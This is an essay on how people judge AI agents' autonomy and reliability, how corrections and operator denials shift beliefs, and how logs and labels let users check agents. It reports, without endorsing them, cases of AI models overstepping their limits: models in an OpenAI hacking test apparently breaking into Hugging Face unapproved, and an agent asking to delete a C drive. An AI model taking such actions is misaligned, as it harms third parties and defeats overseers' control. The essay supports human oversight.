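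Asking the four questions about autonomy shows that Woodward and the headlines were each partly right. People at OpenAI approved and started a test of hacking ability, and they set the models the goal of doing well on it. By the company's account, nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target or approved the break-in, and nobody there knew about it until about a week later. The models therefore had little autonomy over the goal but a great deal over how to pursue it. The missing prompt is the most useful thing OpenAI could still publish, because it would show whether the researchers had told the models to stay inside the test.

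## How beliefs about autonomy change reliance

People who use agents at work have to decide how closely to watch them. Some read every command before approving it, while others approve everything and leave the agent unattended. Their beliefs about the agent's autonomy affect that choice, as do their beliefs about how often it makes mistakes, and people easily confuse the two.

### Trust that fits the system

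Trust can match a system's capabilities on average without helping people decide when to rely on it. Lee and See therefore distinguish calibration, the overall match between trust and capabilities, from resolution and specificity.

Resolution is how well a person's trust distinguishes good systems from bad ones. If one agent gets 95% of its tasks right and another gets 60%, someone who trusts them almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A programmer with high functional specificity might trust an agent to write tests but not to delete files. One with high temporal specificity would trust it less just after an update.

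People say they trust chatbots more on some subjects than others. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots' information at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and law, but only 38% did on personal relationships. The survey did not test the chatbots, so the similar levels of trust on the first five subjects could mean that people don't distinguish between those subjects or that chatbots are about equally good at all five.

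In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two ways people can get reliance on automation wrong. Misuse is relying on it when they shouldn't, even without bad intent. Lee and See's examples include pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as the paper mill operators did.

A programmer who thinks an agent is careless but approves its command because of a deadline has misused it without overtrusting it.

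### A hundred decisions

To measure how well people rely on a system, researchers need to know both how often people accept its correct output and how often they reject its incorrect output, neither of which a trust questionnaire measures.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of programmers review the same 100 changes proposed by a coding agent, of which 80 are correct and 20 are faulty. The groups report the same average trust and each accept 80 changes.

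| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct changes accepted, out of 80 | 78 | 64 |
| Faulty changes rejected, out of 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Correct changes rejected (disuse) | 2 | 16 |
| Faulty changes accepted (misuse) | 2 | 16 |
| Good decisions, out of 100 | 96 | 68 |

Group B accepts 80% of the correct changes and 80% of the faulty ones, so its members would do just as well by approving 80% of changes at random. Yet their trust looks perfectly calibrated, because they accept 80% of the output of an agent that is right 80% of the time. They would make more good decisions (80 out of 100) if they accepted every change without looking.

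Accepting everything is only sensible if mistakes are cheap. Say that a faulty change takes ten hours to repair and a wrongly rejected one takes an hour to redo by hand:

- Group A loses 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 hours.
- Group B loses 16 × 10 + 16 × 1 = 176 hours.
- Accepting everything loses 20 × 10 = 200 hours.
- Rejecting everything loses 80 × 1 = 80 hours.

At these costs, Group B would be better off without the agent, while Group A gains a lot from it.

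A general readiness to trust machines doesn't seem to put people in Group B. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman on automation whose reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%.

Approval rates are also easy to misread, because a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. If only five requests in 100 are harmful, a person who approves 93 could have approved all five or none of them.

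### Independent and reliable are different things

Lee and See list three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a system: how well it performs (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). Reliability falls under performance and autonomy mostly under process, though who set the goal is closer to purpose. A long record of good work is therefore evidence that an agent is reliable, but people can't tell from it whether anybody was checking the work.

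People can combine the two beliefs in any way, and each combination gives them a reason to behave differently.

| | They think it is reliable | They think it is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| They think it works independently | They give it large tasks and seldom check | They check every step, or keep it away from anything important |
| They think someone supervises it closely | They seldom check, and expect someone to catch the rare mistake | They may leave it unwatched anyway, because they think catching mistakes is somebody else's job |

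People in the last group have underestimated the agent's autonomy if nobody is supervising it. Evidence about its mistakes does little to help them, because they already believe it makes plenty. They will start checking its work only if they learn that nobody else is.

Overestimating an agent's autonomy can lead people to restrict it needlessly or, by accident, to supervise it well. A manager who thinks an agent starts work by itself at night may take away its permissions, although a colleague scheduled the run and needs the results. But a programmer who makes the same mistake might read the logs every morning and catch a real fault.

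Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, such as a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% were more willing to grant them in such an environment. This is reasonable if the sandbox limits the agent in the ways people think it does. One interviewee said that an agent in a confined environment had asked to delete the computer's C drive.

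The human supervisor may be less attentive than colleagues assume. In the survey, 20.6% approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. The log still records each of those approvals as a human decision, so someone who reads it later could conclude that a person had checked a file deletion when they had approved it without checking.

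Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The agent sometimes went beyond what it was supposed to do, and in most of those cases a participant had explicitly approved the action.

Neither study varied people's beliefs about supervision and then measured how closely they watched, so the behavior in the table is mostly inferred, with some support from what practitioners say they do.

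### What people learn from a track record

If people could judge a system's reliability from experience, many false beliefs about it would do little harm. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first of four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, half of them about physics. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, GPT-4.5, and could change each answer afterward.

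The researchers secretly told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it disagreed with the student, whether the student was right or wrong. Students found out the correct answer after each conversation. A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that they never found out the correct answers.

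| The model's record on the first four questions | Students who adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

On a fifth question, students who got no feedback followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. Feedback helped, but 61% still followed the model that had always been wrong. Each student had felt very unsure about the fifth question, which made persuasion easier. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

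The students in the first experiment resembled Group B. On the fifth question, they adopted the model's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. They were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones when they knew more. The first four questions were ones they had felt sure about. Across both experiments, when the model disagreed with students on the first question, they switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong.

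In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had discussed the questions with the model and received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the model had always been right before, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

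The 67% had correctly concluded from the evidence that the model was reliable, but that belief misled them as soon as the model changed. Their trust lacked temporal specificity, meaning it did not adjust as the model's reliability changed, but they had no warning that the fifth question would be different. Users of a coding agent can be in the same position after an update. After a good month, they are less likely to check the agent's work and so more likely to miss the first day it gets worse.

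Talking with the model made students more likely to follow its bad advice. Averaged over the different records, 42% of students gave up their correct answer after a conversation with the model, compared with 17% after a one-line message that stated the wrong answer without argument. In the fourth experiment, students followed the model 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time.

Students in the first experiment judged fairly well how often the model was wrong, but this did not help them tell who was directing it, a question closer to autonomy. When the model had always been wrong, they gave nearly equal ratings to the possibility that it had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and the possibility that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9), which was the correct explanation. People can learn from feedback not to follow a system without learning whether it is malfunctioning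 or obeying an instruction they can't see.

Beliefs also affected behavior less than one might expect. In the second experiment, students thought the always-wrong model was wrong more often than the always-right one (average ratings of 4.0 and 3.0 out of 7), yet they followed both equally. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that describing language models as companions changed people's beliefs about them but hardly changed how much people relied on them.

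These experiments tested students on short quizzes with nothing at stake, and four questions are a very short track record. Programmers who use an agent for months get much more feedback. Some of it comes immediately, as when a test fails, but nobody may notice a deleted backup until somebody needs it.

### Explanations that raise trust too far

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of what happens when people learn why an automated system fails. Participants looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

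Participants trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, which is likely to lead to disuse. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

Explaining why a system sometimes fails doesn't necessarily help people recognize its failures. Suppose such an explanation persuades Group B to accept 95% of all changes instead of 80%. The group now accepts 76 correct changes and 19 faulty ones, so its good decisions rise from 68 to 77. But at ten hours for each faulty change accepted and one hour for each correct change rejected, its losses also rise, from 176 hours to 194. The explanation has reduced disuse and increased misuse, and the group still can't tell good changes from bad.

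Explanations of a particular answer can better help people judge how much to rely on it. In-Mind describes a 2024 experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter in which people estimated numbers with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one. But they gave it less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice was poor, so they were taking the explanation's content into account.

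Other evidence is mixed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI advice without improving the decisions people and AI made together. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when the sources barely support the claim.

### What drivers do with their theories

Drivers of semi-autonomous cars get faster feedback than most users of AI systems. These cars can steer and control their speed, but the driver must be ready to take over. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American owners of such cars, 12 of whom drove Teslas. All had owned their cars for at least six months.

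The drivers' folk theories were mostly about what the car could see. One concluded that the car would not "avoid anything that does not look like a cone". Another thought that it sensed everything in a busy street and stopped because there was too much to deal with. A third took over at a construction site after the car tried to follow lane markings that disappeared under a concrete barrier.

Drivers used these theories to decide when to rely on the car. Many used the automation on familiar highways and avoided it in crowded places. One man said that on a highway you could "sing and dance and eat dinner" as long as you held the wheel and watched the road. He also said driving with the automation had been exhausting because he was always "a 100th of a second away from grabbing it".

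Drivers can respond sensibly to a fault without knowing its cause. Several described "phantom braking", when the car slows suddenly for no visible reason, and could not work out what triggered it. One of them did not trust the automation in snow, because sudden braking on a slick road could make the car skid.

Perry and Ammari's interviews show that drivers use folk theories to decide when to rely on a car. The researchers did not test whether those theories were right or whether drivers with better theories took over at better moments.

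One woman cut back on some of her car's automated features because of a crash she had only heard about. According to a news report, the manufacturer had blamed the driver for choosing the shortest following distance. But she also thought the short distance was necessary where she lived, because other drivers cut into any larger gap. From the story, she could not tell whether following closely was more dangerous than leaving room for other cars to cut in.

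### When everyone believes the same thing

If that woman had belonged to a close community of drivers, the same story might have changed how all of them drove. Shared beliefs matter because errors partly cancel out only when people make them independently.

Suppose ten programmers use the same agent, and each has a 20% chance of reading a particular kind of request carefully enough to notice a fault. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Now suppose they all believe the same story. If they have heard that the operator's staff review every deletion, none of them reads the requests, and if they have heard that nobody does, all of them read carefully. If there is a 20% chance that they have heard the second story, each programmer is as likely to read carefully as before, but the chance that anyone notices the fault is only 20%.

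The same thing happens when a community estimates how reliable an agent is. Imagine that 200 people each guess its accuracy, and that their errors typically have a size (standard deviation) of σ = 20 percentage points. If a share ρ of the variance in those errors comes from a story they have all heard, the typical error of the group's average is:

σ × √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

With no shared story, ρ is 0 and the group's average is typically off by only 1.4 points. If the story accounts for half of the variance, the average is typically off by 14.2 points, and adding another thousand people would barely reduce that error. A group whose members all agree may look well informed when they have only heard the same report many times.

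A programmer who trusts an agent too much can still lose a file, even if a colleague who trusts it too little brings the group's average trust to the right level. Sharing a belief can also help when the belief is true. If one person discovers that an agent deletes any file with "old" in its name, they can warn everyone else before they lose files too.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, found that the autonomy they allowed varied much more between developers than between activities. This suggests low functional specificity, with developers following their own habits more than the risks of the task. The study recommends that teams agree on permissions. A shared rule would restrain the most careless members, but if the rule is wrong, everyone will make the same mistake. Developers' differing habits may now give teams some protection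 against that.

Researchers have mostly measured how individuals respond. The students in Jones and colleagues' study did not discuss their advisors with other students. None of the drivers in Perry and Ammari's study knew whether other drivers had met the same faults, so the study can't show what happens when a community pools its experience. Lee and See noted in 2004 that gossip and reputation affect how much people trust someone they have never met, but that very little research had tested this for automation.

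There is better evidence that shared theories can coordinate what people do. Perry and Ammari cite a study by Zhao of Chinese social media users who used common theories about the platforms' algorithms to promote posts together, and who sometimes fell out when their theories conflicted. But coordinating differs from relying on a system well, and promoting a post is quite different from supervising an agent. It is plausible that one story can change a whole community's reliance on an AI agent, but this is still an inference.

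*Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that conversation logs leave people's beliefs and later decisions mostly unobserved, so logs alone could not show whether people learned something from a story about an AI system's autonomy or only became more suspicious. A company could learn more from its records of which agent actions its staff approved before and after a story spread, if reviewers who didn't know the dates judged which actions were harmful. If staff began rejecting harmful and harmless actions equally often, the story only made them more suspicious. If they rejected more of the harmful actions and kept approving the rest, they learned something from the story, whether or not it was true.

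## What denials and reassurance do to a rumor

Operators usually deny damaging stories about their AI systems. A denial can weaken people's belief in the story, calm them, or restore their liking for the operator, and it may do one of these without the others. Psychologists have tested all three effects, mostly with rumors about food, public budgets and computer viruses.

### Worms in the hamburgers

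In the late 1970s, a rumor spread in the United States that McDonald's put worms in its hamburgers. The company denied it, arguing among other things that worm meat cost more than beef. *Using information processing theory to design marketing strategies* (Tybout, Calder and Sternthal, 1981) tested this kind of denial on students who had watched a television program with McDonald's commercials. Someone working with the researchers mentioned the rumor aloud, which lowered the students' opinion of McDonald's. Their opinion did not recover when the experimenter told them the rumor was false and gave reasons.

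Two other approaches did work. In one, the students heard about a good French restaurant that made a sauce from worms, so they associated worms with something more pleasant. In the other, they answered questions about the McDonald's they usually went to, such as where it was, which led them to think about ordinary visits.

Tybout and colleagues based both approaches on a theory of memory. After hearing the rumor, a person who thinks of McDonald's may also think of worms, even without believing the story. A denial mentions worms and hamburgers together again, so it does little to separate them.

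The experiment measured people's opinion of McDonald's, so it doesn't show that the denial failed to change their beliefs. Both successful approaches would have worked even if the hamburgers had contained worms. An operator could copy them by asking worried programmers to describe the most useful thing its coding agent had done for them. The programmers might then like the agent more, but they would have learned nothing about whether it deletes files.

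Denials do better when researchers measure belief and worry. *Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages* (Bordia, DiFonzo and colleagues, 2005) reports three laboratory studies of a rumor about an e-mail virus. Denials with strong arguments and a calming tone reduced both belief and anxiety, although the researchers describe the support for this as partial. The denial's wording and the credibility of its source made a visible difference only to people who felt that the rumor concerned them personally. Members of a community that depends on an AI system nearly always feel that way, so they are the most likely to notice a weak argument.

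### What corrections achieve on average

Much more research exists on correcting false claims in general. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined the results of 65 tests. They express the effect of a correction as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the correction makes no difference. The last column of the table converts *r* into a more familiar form. It takes one random person who saw the correction and one who didn't, and estimates how often the first believes the false claim less. Without any effect, this would happen 50% of the time. (The conversion assumes groups of equal size and answers that follow a bell curve.)

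| False claims about… | *r* | Corrected person believes it less |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | .35 | 70% |
| Things the researchers made up | .48 | 78% |
| Things people had met in real life | .14 | 58% |
| Health | .27 | 65% |
| Marketing | .18 | 60% |
| Politics | .15 | 58% |

Corrections work much better on claims that researchers invented than on real ones, probably because nobody had believed the invented claims for months or heard them from friends. A rumor about an AI system is a real claim about a company's product, so operators should expect results closer to 58% or 60% than to 78%.

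A false claim may still influence people after a successful correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment, in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and then read that they did not. When asked later what could have caused explosions during the fire, many still mention chemicals, although they remember the details of the report well. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the remaining influence was real but very small on average (*r* = −.05).

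In a widely discussed 2023 analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 75 studies of false claims about science and concluded that attempts to correct them were unsuccessful on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues rejected that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). The 2023 analysis averaged together studies that measure how much belief a correction removes and studies that measure how much remains. Suppose that people rate a false claim's truth at 6 out of 10 after hearing it, at 4 after also hearing a correction, and at 3 if they never heard it. The correction has removed two of the three points that the claim added, and one remains.

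Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects that this is like averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five they still wanted to lose, and concluding that the diet had no effect. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had combined several kinds of study to judge how well debunking works, but that doesn't answer the objection. Albarracín also co-wrote a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that corrections generally reduce false beliefs without eliminating them.

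### How quickly the effect fades

Corrections lose much of their effect within a week. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, had people read short news reports about events like a house fire or a car crash. Some reports gave a false cause, and some of those then corrected it. On a standard measure, the correction's effect was 0.89 for people who answered questions immediately and 0.39 for those who answered a week later.

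According to van der Linden and colleagues, this happens mainly because people forget the correction or forget that it came from a credible source. Corrections also weakened over time in the experiments in *You don’t have to tell a story!*, where people got 81% of memory questions right immediately and 62% after a delay. But some effect can last. The consensus statement mentions a study in which corrections still helped after up to two years. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports that the most durable corrections showed the false headline together with the true one.

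A single denial posted on the day a rumor peaks will therefore do less good than that day's reaction suggests. The rumor may circulate for weeks, while most people see the denial once. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work less well when people have already heard the false claim several times, and better when they come from whoever first made the claim. A programmer who withdraws a mistaken bug report may convince more colleagues than the operator can.

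Corrections are also more convincing when they supply a coherent alternative explanation. Someone who hears only that the agent did not delete their files still has no other explanation for the loss, so the old one remains attractive. Telling them that a cleanup script their team scheduled in May deleted the files gives them another cause, which they can look up.

### Why corrections rarely backfire

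Communications advisers used to warn that a denial could make a rumor stronger. *The boomerang effect of rumour denials*, the description of a research project from 2002 to 2004, states that a simple denial can often increase belief in the rumor. One proposed reason was that a correction has to mention the false claim, and people tend to believe claims they have heard before.

The evidence that corrections backfire was always thin. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), the only clear demonstration came from an unpublished manuscript about a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) reports a replication of a later vaccine experiment that had also found a backfire effect. The researchers measured each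 outcome with several questions instead of one and did not find the effect. Answers to a single question vary a good deal by chance, so a chance rise in belief after a correction can be mistaken for a backfire.

Another proposed reason was that people defend beliefs that matter to their politics. In 2005 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that a correction made conservatives more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. *Processing political misinformation* reports that the correction worked normally when they tried again in 2006. Its own two experiments also found no backfire.

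Prike and colleagues tested whether a correction backfires when people learn of a false claim only through its denial, the case where a backfire seemed most likely. Their first two experiments found no increase in belief, either immediately or a week later. An operator therefore has little reason to fear that an ordinary correction will spread belief in a rumor to people who had not heard it.

### When the accused party does the denying

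Most of these experiments used corrections from people with nothing to gain, such as the police or a newspaper. An operator that denies a rumor about its own system has something to gain, and Prike and colleagues tested denials of this kind in their third experiment. They chose two reports whose denials an earlier group of readers had found fairly believable, and two whose denials readers had doubted. In one of the doubted denials, a city spokesperson said the cost of a new stadium had not caused the city's budget deficit. In the other, an athlete's agent said a failed drug test was not why a team had dropped the athlete. None of the 276 participants had seen the accusation before they read the denial.

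On rating scales, the believable denials reduced belief in the false cause (an effect of 0.47), while the self-interested ones had almost no effect (0.06). When people answered in their own words, the self-interested denials made them more likely to name the denied cause. One participant reasoned, "They say it was not due to the sports arena ..."

This evidence is only suggestive, because each kind of denial appeared in just two stories, and the stories differed in more than who was speaking. For example, a budget deficit and a house fire invite different guesses. But the result fits *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*, an older study by Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz. In that study, denials reduced belief and anxiety more when people thought the speaker was honest. The speaker's knowledge and status had no overall effect of their own, so having a more senior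 executive repeat the denial may not help.

*Processing political misinformation* gives some reason for caution, because the source of a correction mattered less than the researchers had expected. But they were studying political sympathies, and a source from the opposing party is different from one with something to hide.

Prike and colleagues suggest that people who distrust self-serving denials may be "fully justified". That depends on whether the speaker would have denied the accusation even if it were true.

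### A test for reassurance

The test needs two estimates. One is how likely the operator would be to make a statement if the suspicion were false, and the other is how likely it would be to make the same statement if the suspicion were true. Dividing them gives the likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(statement, if the suspicion is false) ÷ P(statement, if the suspicion is true)

To get the new odds that the suspicion is false, a listener multiplies the old odds by this ratio. If the operator would have said the same thing whether or not the suspicion was true, the ratio is 1 and a careful listener's odds don't change.

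Suppose that users suspect a company's agent of starting work at night without anyone scheduling it, and that one of them thinks there is a 40% chance that this is true. The company could issue any of these statements:

- **A:** "Your trust and safety are our highest priority."
- **B:** "Our agent never starts work on its own."
- **C:** "Your log shows every run since March 1 and who scheduled it. Compare it with your own server's records, and publish any run that is missing."

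| | Chance of saying it if the suspicion is false | Chance of saying it if it is true | Ratio | Listener's suspicion afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 1 | 40% |
| B | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 36% |
| C | 50% | 5% | 10 | 6% |

The percentages are invented, but the reasoning behind them applies generally. Any company can say A. A company whose agent starts work at night might say B because it hasn't looked, doesn't count timers as the agent acting "on its own", or is lying. That company would be foolish to say C, because customers could use their own records to disprove it within a day. Only C passes the test, and it would fail if customers had no records or the company expected nobody to check them.

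Even an innocent company might not say C, because checking the logs takes work. But if users know that the company could easily say C, its failure to do so should raise their suspicion from 40% to 56%, under the same estimates.

The result depends on how much the listener trusts the company, as it did for the two readers of OpenAI's announcement. This is why honesty mattered so much in the rumor experiments. If a listener lowers the 75% for B to 5%, B alone reduces their suspicion from 40% to 4%. A plain denial can therefore be strong evidence if it comes from someone known to admit faults.

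The ratio can also be below 1, in which case distrusting a denial is reasonable. A reader who has never heard that a stadium wrecked a city's budget may infer from a denial that somebody has made the accusation, and people make such accusations more often when they are true. Couriers who have been discussing a rumor for weeks already know about the accusation, so a denial doesn't give them this reason to be more suspicious.

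An honest denial can also be weak evidence, because a speaker who doesn't know whether the suspicion is true will make the same sincere statement either way. Anthropic's early denials about Claude Code partly had this weakness because the company had not yet found its own bug. Adam Mosseri's denial that Instagram listens to users was slightly better because it mentioned an indicator on the phone that people could check.

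### British beef

The British government's statements about beef are a well-documented example of sincere reassurance that went beyond the evidence. In 1986, government scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), which destroys the brains of cattle. In February 1989, a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to humans remote. It relied largely on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, which had been common for two centuries without any sign that people caught it. The working party warned that the implications would be extremely serious if its judgment was wrong. Later that year, the government banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the disease from human food.

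In May 1990 scientists reported that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, and many schools stopped serving beef. The chief medical officer, Donald Acheson, announced that everyone could eat beef safely, including children and hospital patients. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. Ministers kept giving similar assurances for nearly six years. Then, on March 20, 1996, the health secretary told Parliament that doctors had found 10 cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

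The official inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote, and that they had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. It concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake", and that in 1996 the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. For years, people had cited Southwood's provisional opinion as if it were a scientific certainty and had forgotten the warning that came with it.

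Acheson would probably have said the same thing in 1990 whether or not BSE could infect people. The disease takes years to produce symptoms, so doctors would have seen no human cases by then either way. The comparison with scrapie was real evidence, but the cat's illness had just weakened it, since scrapie was not known to infect cats. Gummer's hamburger was good evidence that he believed his advisers, but he knew no more than they did, so it was not evidence about beef.

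The reassurance also made the precautions less effective. The inquiry found that the government had not communicated the possible risk to humans even to the people enforcing the ban on cattle organs. If beef was safe, removing every piece of spinal cord looked like a formality, and in 1995 inspectors found carcasses that had left the slaughterhouse line with pieces still attached. An operator that tells its customers an agent can't do harm may likewise persuade its own reviewers to stop reading the agent's commands.

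The government could have made a statement that passed the test. In the same month as Gummer's hamburger, it set up a unit in Edinburgh to look for unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which later found the 10 cases. Ministers could have said they thought the risk was small, they had banned certain organs in case they were wrong, and a change in the pattern of human cases would prove them wrong.

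### The case for reassuring people

Most scares turn out to be false or exaggerated, so an official who always says there is nothing to worry about will usually be right. But the official will say the same thing when there is a real danger, so a record of being right doesn't help anyone recognize the danger.

False alarms also do harm. In October 1995, British regulators warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The increase was from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women heard only "doubled" and stopped taking the pill. Researchers later estimated that the scare led to about 13,000 more abortions in England and Wales the following year. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in Italy that found lower childhood immunization rates after media coverage of a false link between vaccines and autism. A community that stops using a safe and helpful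 AI system because of a rumor may also lose something, even if only income or time.

Saying nothing is a poor alternative. If rumors need ambiguity, as Allport and Postman thought, an operator that stays silent until it finishes investigating leaves the ambiguity in place while people work out their own explanations. It can say early on what it knows, what it doesn't know and when it will report again. For example, it could say, "We don't yet know why the agent deleted these files, and we have switched off deletion until we do." This gives people a reason to worry less, and they can confirm it by trying to delete a file.

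Some people also need a brief answer. A courier who has 20 seconds to decide whether to decline a job can't study a pay formula, and a very anxious person may not take in a technical explanation. The e-mail virus experiments support a calming tone as long as strong arguments come with it. The short answer can also come from a trusted colleague or union representative who has studied the evidence. The listener then relies on that person's honesty, as people do for most of what they know.

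These are good arguments for speaking early, calmly and briefly, but they don't make an empty statement informative. A and B might well be the right things to tell a frightened customer, provided that nobody later counts them as evidence.

### Campaigns that exaggerate autonomy

Companies also run campaigns that make their AI systems sound more independent than they are. The same test applies in reverse, by asking whether a company would make the claim if its system did not have that much autonomy. A company with 200 clerks in the background, as Nate allegedly had, has as much reason to say "Our agent runs your accounts department by itself" as a company whose agent does the work.

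Warnings about a model's power can fail for the same reason, as the skeptics of OpenAI's announcement argued. A company gives much better evidence of what an agent can do alone when it says, "Last month our staff had to correct 9 of every 100 invoices," because it is admitting a weakness and customers can compare the figure with the corrections they saw.

Frightening exaggerations may be harder to take back than flattering ones. *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19* (2021) reports that corrections reduced the effects of favorable and unfavorable false messages about equally. The unfavorable messages had influenced people more, so more of their influence remained. If this also holds for AI systems, a company that advertises its agent as barely controllable will later have trouble persuading customers that the agent can't send an e-mail without their approval.

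Some companies describe the same product differently to different audiences. If a company tells investors that its agent works alone and tells regulators that a person approves everything it does, each statement is what that audience wanted to hear. The company would be about as likely to make it whether or not it was true, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. But someone who reads both statements learns that at least one is false.

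## Ways for operators to let people check

A customer who catches a company contradicting itself needs more facts to find out what is true. Operators can provide these facts in several ways, which suit different people and different questions about who set a goal, started an action, approved it or knew about it.

### Dated notices of changes

Operators can publish a dated notice whenever they change a model, a default setting or the model's standing instructions. Notices help most when users keep records, because users can then compare the date with the day their results got worse. Someone who thinks an agent has decided to be lazy may learn that the operator lowered a setting that week, which corrects an overestimate of the agent's autonomy. A notice can also correct an underestimate. For example, Claude Code users who suspected a hidden throttle could learn from a notice that the model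 now helped determine how long it thought.

Notices are more useful when users can undo the change, because a programmer can then run the same 50 tasks with the old setting and the new one. Some operators also let software developers use dated versions of a model, which allows a similar comparison if the harness stays the same.

An operator can't announce a bug it hasn't found, and many users don't read notices, as Anthropic discovered with its effort setting. Long lists of changes also make it more likely that a change will precede a complaint by coincidence. If an operator makes 40 changes a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the three days before a particular complaint is 1 − e^(−40 × 3/365), or about 28%. With 200 changes a year, it is about 81%, and most users who complain could truthfully say "They changed something just before my agent broke", whatever the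 cause. Operators should therefore state in each notice what they expect each change to affect, so that users can rule out most of the changes.

### Logs that users can read

A log of an agent's actions can answer all four questions about autonomy if the operator designs it to. In the invented case of the deleted configuration file, it would need these entries:

| Question | What to record | The deleted file |
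|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The request, and any instruction from the operator | The programmer asked for passing tests |
| Who started the action? | A person, a timer or the agent | The agent chose to delete the file during her session |
| Who approved it? | A click, or the standing permission and its date | A permission she gave three weeks earlier |
| Who knew? | Any alert, and who opened it | Nobody |

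This log would correct the manager's belief that an employee typed the command, and anyone's belief that the agent invented its own goal. It wouldn't show whether somebody who clicked "yes" had read the request. If it leaves out the operator's hidden instructions, the operator should at least record that they existed and when they last changed.

The record of an agent's actions can also be too long to check. If an agent takes 400 actions and each takes three seconds to read, checking them all takes 20 minutes. A filter that shows only deletions, payments and outgoing messages might leave six. Filtering by a fixed rule is safer than relying on the agent's own summary, which might omit the action that matters.

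People who distrust an operator may also suspect it of editing the log. A hash, a short code that a program calculates from a text, can help reveal edits. With a sound hashing method, changing one letter gives a completely different code.

1. The operator calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code.
2. The user's computer saves the latest code.
3. If the operator later alters an old entry, every code from that point on changes, and the latest one no longer matches the user's copy.

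Browser makers already rely on public logs built on a similar principle to catch fraudulent website certificates. Users can use the codes to check that nobody rewrote the log after they saved a copy, but not that the log was complete to begin with. To check that, they need separate records, such as those from their own servers.

### Labels for human involvement

Labels can show customers when a person is involved. They can correct the belief that hidden workers do everything, as in the rumors about Waymo, and the belief that software works alone when a person actually approves each result. "Human-reviewed" isn't much help, because it could mean a careful check or a reflexive click. "A person checked this receipt after you left and changed one item" shows what the person did and when, and customers can compare it with what they bought.

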